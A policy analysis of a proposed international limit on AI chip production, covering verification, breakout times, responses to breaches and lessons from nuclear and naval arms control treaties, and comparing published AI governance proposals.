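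The draft by Scher and colleagues has stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, with tracking, but each equipment sale would need approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The rules differ because a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can keep producing chips for many years. Scher and colleagues particularly worry about a country that joins, builds a supply chain with other members' help and then withdraws.

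The reasoning is sound, but China would find the rule hard to accept. Either council member could veto the other's purchases, and China is the one that needs foreign lithography machines. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, so China could not easily develop replacements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the two that would cap production would also control fab equipment.

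A treaty could also require countries to close surplus fabs or put their machines in storage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests confirming closures with satellite images and electricity readings. A seal on a stored machine reveals tampering but adds almost no delay. Moving the machine to another country adds a delay while it is brought back, installed and tested. If that took nine months, the country with capacity for twice its quota would need 20 months instead of 11 to make 3 million extra chips.

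Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran started from the warning time they wanted and worked back to the number of centrifuges Iran could keep. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, put the surplus in storage under IAEA monitoring, and gave up most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. Chip negotiators could also choose a warning time first and use it to set the limit on production capacity.

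Notice periods give other members time to react to an announced withdrawal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier treaty text for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government planning a breakout would probably not comply, but its refusal would warn the others. The condition might also discourage countries from joining, since a member that later withdrew would lose its AI industry.

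The most drastic option is to dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues say that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling because they think that monitoring can make existing chips safe enough to keep using, and that the extra warning time from a slower rebuild is not clearly worth the loss of the chips and factories.

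### Responding to a breach

Most breaches would begin as disputes over a count or a late report. Under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action. The table roughly assesses the main responses to a serious breach.

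| Response | Time to take effect | Effect on a country with its own supply chain | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold new machines | Years | Slows expansion, but existing fabs keep running | Low |
| Withhold servicing and parts | Perhaps 6–12 months | Strong only while its machines are foreign | Moderate |
| Withhold memory or packaging | About 2 months, once stocks run out | Little if it makes its own | Moderate |
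| Trade sanctions | Months to years | Costly, but may not change its policy | Moderate |
| Suspend the other side's limits | About 5 months | Offsets its gains if the others have spare capacity | High |
| Sabotage or force | Days | Can stop production directly | Very high |

Withholding chipmaking machines has a good record of slowing a country down. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes SMIC's failure to get past the 7-nanometre process to American and allied equipment controls. The machines also take a long time to replace. According to IAPS, ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years bringing EUV to market. But a new embargo does little to a fab that already has its equipment, and China is trying to rely less on foreign machines. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Chinese fabs have been told to buy half of their chipmaking tools at home.

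Servicing gives foreign governments more influence over existing fabs. If CNAS is right that China's DUV machines would deteriorate badly within a year without it, a cutoff would take effect within the 12 to 25 months that Huawei would need for the breakout described above. China's dependence on foreign servicing would therefore be useful for enforcing a treaty, although the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which found that gaps in the servicing rules let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools, treats this as a failure. If Washington and its allies cut off servicing now, they could no longer withhold it in response to a breach, and Chinese engineers would have had years to learn to service the machines themselves.

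Withholding memory or packaging would take effect fastest, because both come late in production. It would hurt China less each year as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. The United States is in principle more exposed, since its companies depend on Taiwanese packaging and get most of their memory from South Korea. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection and would hardly dare to cut off American companies. China would know this, and might insist on keeping spare factories as insurance.

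North Korea and Iran are less encouraging examples of how the world can deal with a country that seeks forbidden technology than the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The United States and China are also far harder to sanction than either country, because so many other countries trade with them.

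#### Suspending the limits

A country can threaten to stop observing a production limit if the other country breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines whether such a threat is credible, using a model of a pause in AI development rather than a chip limit, with illustrative payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both sides keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. The threat is credible in this model because a country that catches its rival breaking the pause does better by racing than by waiting.

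The result depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If the chance were 60%, his formula would give a payoff of 0.4 for racing, and the country would do better to keep waiting. So the governments most afraid of AI, which have the strongest reason to sign, would find it hardest to make this threat.

For chips, the threat also requires spare capacity. Suppose the country that can produce twice its quota starts overproducing, and the other responds three months later. After a year, the first has 3.5 million extra chips. The second has 200,000 extra if its spare capacity is only 10%, or 2 million if it too could double its output. Spare factories therefore make a breakout possible but also deter one. Equal limits on capacity would reduce the danger without leaving one side unable to respond, though China would first have to build a great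 deal of capacity to match America's.

#### Sabotage and force

The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets members act against a country that is trying to build superintelligence, if milder measures fail or there is no time for them. They could sabotage its AI development through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military means. The acting country must publicly explain its purpose and say when it will stop. Other members agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

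A country whose factories were under attack might not honour that promise. If the target were China or the United States, the attack could lead to war between nuclear powers. An attack would also be hard to justify by a breach of the production limit alone, because extra chips can do ordinary work and the draft requires credible evidence of efforts towards superintelligence.

Attacks can also fail, or make a programme harder to monitor. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of much of its enriched uranium. The threat of force may still deter some governments. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that if countries with their own chips doubt that a breakout can be stopped,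 they may abandon the agreement and join the race.

### What inspectors would have to catch, and how soon

The usual test for verification, early enough warning to respond, can be written as:

detection time + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time

The size of violation that matters depends on what the parties fear. If they fear losing ground to each other, they should measure a violation against their stocks. If two rivals had 10 million H100-equivalents each, an extra 3 million would give one of them a 30% lead. That is about three and a half months' growth at the industry's recent rate of 2.5 times a year, so even this violation might not be decisive. A plant that hid 28,500 accelerators a month by misreporting its yield would need almost nine years to make 3 million, so an annual audit would be soon enough.

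An open breakout would be faster than a secret one but easier to detect. Inspectors at the fab would notice within days that it was starting more AI wafers. If the government expelled them first, the expulsion would itself be a warning. In either case, the first extra chips would still be several months away.

The parties may instead fear a particular capability that nobody should reach. Better algorithms would then reduce the number of chips that matters. If 3 million extra chips were needed at first and methods improved threefold a year, the breakout times in the earlier example would fall as follows:

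| Years into the agreement | Extra chips needed | With 10% spare capacity | With twice the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 65 months | 11 months |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 25 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 333,000 | 11.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 3 | 111,000 | 7.2 months | 5.2 months |

Suppose governments take two months to decide on a response, and cutting off servicing then takes nine months to stop the fabs. Against the country with twice its quota, they would be too late even if they detected the breach immediately. Against the country with 10% spare capacity, they would initially have up to 54 months to detect a breach. A year later they would have 14 months, and a year after that about three weeks. Limiting capacity gives the parties time that faster inspections cannot, but they would have to keep tightening the limit or find faster ways to respond.

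Gan finds a similar effect in his model. At the start of a pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding computing power that the cheater can use. Inspections that took ten months to expose cheating would be adequate at first but too slow within a year. A production limit should slow the decline in catch-up time, since a cheater would have less new computing power to use.

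The standard also depends on whether monitoring only has to discourage cheating or must reliably stop it. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By his formula, reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even the weaker standard becomes too expensive after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

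## How narrow arms control treaties have led to wider ones

A limit on chip production would leave existing chips, better algorithms and the uses of AI unregulated, so its value depends partly on whether governments would later agree to wider limits. Nuclear history seems to support starting small. Two plans for complete disarmament failed, while several modest treaties came before larger ones. But the big plans were proposed at bad moments in the Cold War, some small treaties were not followed by larger ones, and others left countries free to compete in weapons the treaties didn't cover.

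### Two plans for complete disarmament

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, it would have created an international authority to own or manage every atomic activity that might threaten world security. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that violators would have faced automatic punishment, and that the United States would have given up its bombs only once the authority could stop any other state from building one. Moscow wanted a ban on the weapons to come first. Ten members of the commission voted for the plan that December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

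It is hard to know whether the plan failed because it was so broad. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. A narrower plan that stopped the Soviet programme would presumably have failed too. In November 1948 Soviet officials drafted instructions on a more limited measure, quotas for atomic production, which they considered useless without a ban on the weapons.

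The second attempt came in 1961, when John McCloy for the United States and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet Union agreed on eight principles for "general and complete disarmament". Under the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), countries would disarm in stages with deadlines. Each stage would begin only after the parties had verified the previous one and the inspections for the new one were ready. No country was to gain a military advantage at any stage, and inspectors could go wherever they needed to, without a veto.

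No later nuclear treaty gave inspectors that much access, but the statement was not binding. A footnote to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records Secretary of State Dean Rusk's comment that the statement was "not a disarmament agreement or plan". McCloy had also wanted inspectors to confirm that each country's remaining forces stayed within the agreed levels. Zorin refused because Moscow regarded inspection of its remaining weapons as espionage, so McCloy had to put the demand in a separate letter. A limit on AI chip production would avoid much of this dispute, since inspectors would count new chips at the factory and would not need to inspect most existing ones.

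McCloy and Zorin also disagreed about small steps. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, McCloy wanted to carry out each measure as soon as both sides agreed on it. Zorin accepted that some separate measures could reduce tension, but feared that they would draw attention away from full disarmament. They compromised in the final text, which stated that early measures should help the total programme and form part of it. In 1962 each government presented a complete draft treaty, but they never came close to agreeing on either.

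### From the test ban to START

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into more modest agreements. They set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain in August. Earlier talks had aimed to ban all nuclear tests, but stalled over how many inspections a year each side would allow to investigate suspicious tremors. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Once the negotiators left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, they needed no inspections and finished in under two weeks.

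| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | How the parties could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Their own sensors and satellites |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | New nuclear powers | The arsenals of the five existing ones | International inspectors, but only in states without the bomb |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile launchers and missile defences | Bombers, and the number of warheads per missile | Satellites |
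| INF (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Missiles launched from ships and aircraft | Visits to declared sites, and guards at factory gates |
| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Short-range weapons and stored warheads | Twelve kinds of inspection, including warhead counts on chosen missiles |

The text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed its parties to further steps. The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) summarises the bargain: states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return they kept the right to civilian nuclear energy under inspection and received a commitment to pursue disarmament. On the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks on limiting their missiles. Those talks produced SALT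 I, whose preamble cites the disarmament commitment.

SALT I allowed no inspectors on the ground. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). The parties also promised not to hide weapons deliberately, and they discussed complaints in a standing commission. Nineteen years later, under START I, an American inspector could choose a Soviet missile and have its nose opened to count the warheads, which stayed under a cover.

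### Whether one treaty caused the next

Better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union may have caused both the early treaties and the later ones. The dates fit this explanation well. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed SALT by a year. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never approved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and they did not sign another nuclear treaty until 1987. If small treaties led to larger ones on their own, progress should not have stopped for most of a decade.

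Inspection also advanced for political reasons. Fourteen years of satellite monitoring under SALT had not brought inspectors onto Soviet soil. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons, came to power in 1985, and the next year the Soviet Union agreed at a European conference in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors check its military exercises.

Earlier treaties made later ones quicker to write and easier to run. SALT II's negotiators settled how to count missiles that could carry several warheads, and the START negotiators built on their definitions. The United States set up an inspection agency for INF and used it again for START. It also kept its INF monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant under START until 2009. Negotiators spent nine years on START I but only about a year on New START, which they modeled on START I and completed in 2010.

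Communication links grew in a similar way. War on the Rocks (2026) traces their development from the 1963 hotline to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, whose role the two governments extended to cyber incidents in 2013. The centres also handled the notifications that INF and START required.

So the early treaties probably did little to make leaders want further limits, but they saved a lot of time once leaders wanted them. A production limit on chips could help in the same way, because it would leave behind a register, agreed definitions and trained inspectors, which a wider agreement would need. Time may matter more with AI than it did with missiles, since AI developers could make large gains while negotiators worked out how to count chips.

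### Whether a small treaty gets in the way of a larger one

The test ban partly supports Zorin's worry. Much of the public pressure for a ban came from fear of radioactive fallout, which underground tests mostly avoid. After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests than before. America's military chiefs had supported the ban on the condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground testing. A treaty banning all tests took another 33 years, and it is still not in force.

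A complete ban might not have been possible in 1963, however, even though the proposals of three and seven inspections were close. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer before the final talks began, and the Senate might well have rejected a treaty with so few inspections. The partial ban did stop most fallout, which would have been worthwhile even if no other treaty had followed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example of a partial measure taking the place of a larger one. States without the bomb had to renounce it at once, while the five nuclear powers only had to negotiate about disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the states without the bomb could no longer threaten to let it lapse, and they have since had little success in pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. In May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without agreement, according to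 Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The world's arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 12,241 in January 2025, but most of the cuts came from decisions in Washington and Moscow.

Countries without advanced fabs would face a similar risk under a chip treaty. If they gave up the right to build fabs in return for a promise of shared AI benefits later, they would have little to withhold if the promise was broken. They would do better to make their obligations depend on the benefits arriving by set dates.

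Talks can also take the place of limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Unlike a small treaty, talks can continue for years without restricting anything.

### When the competition moved elsewhere

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The parties scrapped dozens of old and half-built ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. Navies soon treated the maximum as a standard design, and Japan alone completed twelve heavy cruisers between 1926 and 1932.

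The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped the cruiser fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan. So the narrow treaty led to a wider one, partly because of the problem it had created. But the new caps separated heavy cruisers from light ones by gun size. Japan had used up its heavy allowance, so it built four large "light" cruisers of the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns. It designed the ships so that it could later fit 8-inch guns instead, and did so after the treaty expired. The ships were also well over their declared weight, and there were no inspectors to check it.

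The Mogami-class warships were like chips with a removable restriction. In both cases, a good definition helps more than inspectors do, because a ship or chip that complies when inspected can be converted afterwards.

Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. Its navy had resented the ratio from the start, and since 1931 the government had been at odds with the other powers over its occupation of Manchuria. A treaty with tighter rules on cruisers would probably not have survived these disputes.

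SALT I left a larger gap. It capped launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit bombers or the number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Engineers had meanwhile developed MIRVs, sets of warheads that ride on one missile and strike separate targets. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that by 1975 half of America's land-based missiles would carry three warheads each. That would raise the number of warheads on the country's 1,054 land-based launchers from 1,054 to 2,108.

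Washington had planned MIRVs before the talks, so the treaty did not cause this growth, but the negotiators missed a chance to stop it. According to *SALT Treaties*, the year's delay after the invasion of Czechoslovakia gave the United States time to test MIRVs successfully, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1970 the Americans proposed banning MIRV testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed banning production but allowing tests, and Washington objected that it could not check what Soviet factories made. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of the period, describes the outcome as President Nixon's and Henry Kissinger's "MIRV mistake". Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

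Negotiators returned to the problem in 1974, when the two sides agreed in outline on equal totals. A treaty history republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) gives the limit for each side as 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRV systems. By then thousands of extra warheads were in service or on order, and the cap left room for many more. START I cut the number of warheads 19 years after SALT I.

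A chip treaty that capped the number of accelerators but not their speed would leave a similar gap. Developers would exploit it much faster, and the parties might never reach an equivalent of START.

### A production ban that never began

The closest nuclear counterpart to a chip production limit is the proposed fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. No such treaty has been negotiated, but in 1993 the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a verifiable ban. Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, then consulted the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked body in Geneva where governments negotiate arms control treaties. In March 1995 the members agreed on a mandate for talks.

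The main dispute was over material that countries had already made. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that even the word "cut-off" suggests a treaty that covers only future production. Shannon let any delegation raise existing stocks once talks began. This got everyone to accept the mandate, but each side read it differently. UN Geneva (2019) recorded that 24 years later, delegations were still arguing about whether the mandate, with its "constructive ambiguity", covered stocks.

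Pakistan has been the most persistent opponent of a production cut-off. Its *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015) argues that a cut-off would be "cost-free" for countries that have already made far more material than they need and have stopped production. Pakistan would be left permanently with less material than India. It proposed leaving the material inside warheads alone, while countries with larger reserves of unused weapons material would make balanced reductions and put the rest of their stocks under inspection. In 2025 Pakistan again called a treaty limited to future production a "non-starter".

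The supporters also disagreed about verification. The ban proposed in the 1993 resolution included effective international checks, but in 2006 the United States proposed a draft with none, because the Bush administration thought nobody could verify a ban effectively. Pakistan wants inspections of the whole nuclear fuel cycle, while others would inspect only the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

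The conference decides by consensus, so a single member can stop negotiations from starting. Australia got round this rule in 1996, after India blocked the treaty banning all nuclear tests, by taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the treaty can take effect only once 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it, and it is still not in force. A chip agreement needs only a few members at first, so it could start outside any such body, but it would still need China.

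#### How far the comparison with chips goes

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, so it could make Pakistan's argument about a chip limit, that restricting only new production would let the countries with large stocks keep their lead. But plutonium lasts for thousands of years, whereas most AI chips are obsolete or worn out within a decade. If the limit still allows some production, each country's share of the total stock will therefore move towards its share of the production quotas.

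Suppose country A has 40 million chips and country B has 4 million. Both retire their existing chips evenly over five years. A may make 5 million a year and B 2.5 million.

| Years into the agreement | A's stock (millions) | B's stock (millions) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 37 | 5.7 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 31 | 9.1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 2 to 1 |

After five years the old chips are gone and only the quotas matter. If the quotas were instead set at 10 to 1 to match present stocks, A would keep its whole lead, and B would have the same reason as Pakistan to refuse. So the argument over stocks would largely become an argument over quotas, which negotiators can settle by agreeing on a number.

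The first few years would still be a problem. If B feared that A could use its larger stock of chips to reach a decisive advance in that time, a fair ratio in year five would do little to reassure B. B might then ask for limits on how A used its existing chips, which would widen the agreement beyond production.

### What the successes had in common

In most of the successful first agreements, each side could check the other with equipment it already had. They used seismic stations and air samples for the test ban, and satellites for SALT I. Satellites can't count the chips that leave a packaging plant, so negotiators of a first chip treaty would have to secure roughly the kind of on-site inspections that the INF Treaty introduced in 1987, after 24 years of smaller agreements.

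The two sides were also fairly equal, or the weaker one had begun to catch up. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* recounts that the United States proposed a verified freeze on strategic weapons in January 1964. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, which refused. By 1972 the Soviet Union was willing to freeze launchers. The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Pentagon history, gives the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles to America's 1,054, and explains that better American technology made up for the difference. In chips, China today looks more like the Soviet Union of 1964, and might reasonably prefer to wait. But countries sometimes accept unequal cuts. Under INF, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

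In several early treaties, both sides gave up things they could do without. Underground nuclear tests served most of the purposes of atmospheric ones, and missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm. By contrast, Washington and Beijing both want leading AI chips most of all.

Written promises to continue negotiating are as common in the failures as in the successes. SALT I was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it, and talks on SALT II began within months. But the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised in 1995 to start talks on a fissile material cut-off immediately, and in 2000 to finish them within five years, and neither promise had any effect.

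All of this rests on very few cases, and nearly all the successes involve the same two governments in a single long rivalry, so they are hardly independent. People also remember the treaties that led to wider ones better than those that didn't. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and efforts to add them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Historians looking for narrow treaties that grew would leave it out, but anyone estimating the odds for a chip limit should count it as a failure.

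### How long the limits lasted

Most of the Cold War arms control system is gone. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its main terms included a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads a side and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

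New START's omissions became reasons not to replace it. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, complained that the treaty did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and wanted the next agreement to address China's growing arsenal. RFE/RL quotes him calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage because the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. A chip limit that omitted a minor producer could be similarly hard to replace once that producer had grown.

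The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, well before the limits ended, and never resumed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended hopes of a replacement treaty. Even so, both sides seem to have stayed close to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an American finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. Both sides could still watch silos and submarines by satellite, but the parties to a chip limit would lose confidence in it much sooner without inspectors in the factories.

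The expiry did not set off an immediate race either. Experts interviewed for a report carried by Michigan Public (2026) did not expect one, though they thought this could change. Liang reports that in February Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, while the United States had not formally answered Russia's offer. The danger comes partly from unused capacity. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that if both countries abandoned the limits, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. Idle chip factories would create the same danger as soon as a production limit ended.

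These treaties still lasted a long time compared with the pace of AI development. The battleship limits held for 14 years, and the ABM and INF treaties for about three decades each. A chip limit that began in 2028 and lasted 14 years would run until 2042, well beyond the range of median forecasts for the automation of AI research. Agreeing on a limit in time would probably be harder than keeping it for long enough.

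Nuclear arms control negotiations have yet to resume. When the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces to improve the chances of negotiating verified cuts.

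## A separate agreement or part of a wider one

Governments could limit chip production alone, or they could include the limit in an agreement that also controls what people do with the chips. They could also begin by counting chips and set a ceiling later. There are five main designs.

| Design | From the first day | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | A ceiling on new chips, with factory inspections | Nothing promised |
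| Limit plus talks | A ceiling on new chips, with factory inspections | Negotiations on how people use chips |
| Monitoring first | Factories report output and admit inspectors | A ceiling, once the counts work |
| Limit in reserve | Rules on training and use, and a record of new chips | A ceiling, if a council decides on one |
| Use rules only | Rules on training and use | No ceiling |

### What the published plans contain

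Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight documents and sorted their measures by purpose: stopping misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. The documents mostly address the first purpose. Seven of the eight would put inspectors in data centres, while only two, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cap chip production.

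That count makes caps look less popular than they are. Four of the eight documents are studies of verification, a subject that gives little reason to propose a cap. The other four propose agreements, and two of those include a cap. A more serious gap is that none of the eight works out a production cap together with the factory inspections it would need. Three documents call for inspections inside chip factories, but neither of the two with a cap is among them.

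The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs and hold a limit on chip production in reserve. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored building. Factories would keep making chips, because monitored chips are still useful for running existing models.

MIRI's notes on the production rules, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* (If Anyone Builds It), include a fallback in which governments could ban new AI chips altogether if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. A ban would probably be easier to check than a ceiling, since inspectors would only have to confirm that a plant makes no AI chips, without disputes over yields or quotas. It would also mean giving up everything those chips could have done. The notes also describe why a country might join. Members could buy chips and chipmaking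 machines from one another, while outsiders could only rent chips in monitored data centres, and members could revoke that access.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the whole package, the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and investors would lose money, potentially for decades. But in their notes to the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, MIRI's researchers call the text an illustration and expect that different agreements would probably cover different parts of it. A separate treaty on chip production could be one of these agreements.

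Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments stop training above a set amount of computing power. It combines limits built into the hardware, tracking of chips and customers, and legal rules such as export controls and production quotas. They compare these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. The comparison is fair for stopping a particular training run, because a production quota does not affect chips that already exist. But a quota can slow the growth of computing power without any limits built into the chips. They also concede that some of the hardware tools are not ready.

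The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments first take joint control of who receives new chips. They then locate the existing ones, of which the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5%, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models there under a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise together until the mid-2030s. They then pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems for safety research.

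The monitoring technology for these data centres would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. Other researchers think states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify what data centres are computing. If these researchers are right, governments following Plan A would control the supply of chips for several years before they could reliably check what the chips were doing.

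Plan A controls where chips go but lets their number grow quickly, which makes hidden chips matter less. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25%. If governments froze production at the 2026 level, the world would have about 119 million at the end of 2028, and the same project would hold 0.4%. If they halted production, it would hold 0.9%. A large legal stock therefore gives some protection to a government that worries about falling behind a cheating rival, but none if the danger is that anyone at all builds a certain system.

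A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested "Plan A*", a variant that would rely mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power. The commenter thinks that in many cases these restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years. None of the other plans relies so heavily on limiting supply, but this one consists of a few sentences in an online discussion. The estimate is far above the eleven months that a three-year freeze would gain if algorithms kept improving at their present pace. Much of the difference probably comes from how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Another participant claimed, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of computing power.

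Three other proposals have no production limit. The researcher Haydn Belfield has suggested a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without certified rules on frontier AI could not import advanced chips. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would cap training at 10^27 operations and the speed of running systems at 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. His training cap is a thousand times MIRI's and about twice the largest run known to Epoch AI, so it would stop future models while leaving current ones legal. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors would require developers to hold licences and get official approval before training.

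| Proposal | New chips | Use of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Tracked; the council may limit yearly output | No training above 10^24 operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Tracked, with production quotas | Limits built into hardware, licences |
| Plan A | Joint control of buyers; output keeps growing | Audited data centres, shared ceiling on capability |
| Belfield | Exports only to states with certified rules | National rules on frontier AI |
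| Aguirre | Tracked, no ceiling | No training above 10^27 operations |
| Miotti | Registered by location, no ceiling | Approval before training, licences |

### How the five designs compare

The ratings below are rough, and several depend on numbers that negotiators would have to choose.

| Design | Verifiable now | Effect on risk | Cost to civilians | Fairness between the US and China | Resistance to breakout |
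|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | Mostly | A modest delay | High | Depends on the quotas | Low, unless it also limits factories |
| Limit plus talks | Mostly | A modest delay, more if the talks succeed | High | Depends on the quotas | Low, unless it also limits factories |
| Monitoring first | Mostly | None at first | Low | Fairly even, but China reveals more | Low, though it gives warning |
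| Limit in reserve | Chip counts yes, use only partly | Potentially the largest | Low to moderate | Equal votes, but America gives up its lead | Highest, if the council acts in time |
| Use rules only | Only partly | Large while everyone complies | Low to moderate | Leaves America with far more chips | Low, and falls as chips accumulate |

Rules on use have the most direct effect on dangerous training, but the methods needed to verify them are the furthest from ready. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. Those visits would show that the declared chips had stayed in place, but would reveal much less about what the chips were running.

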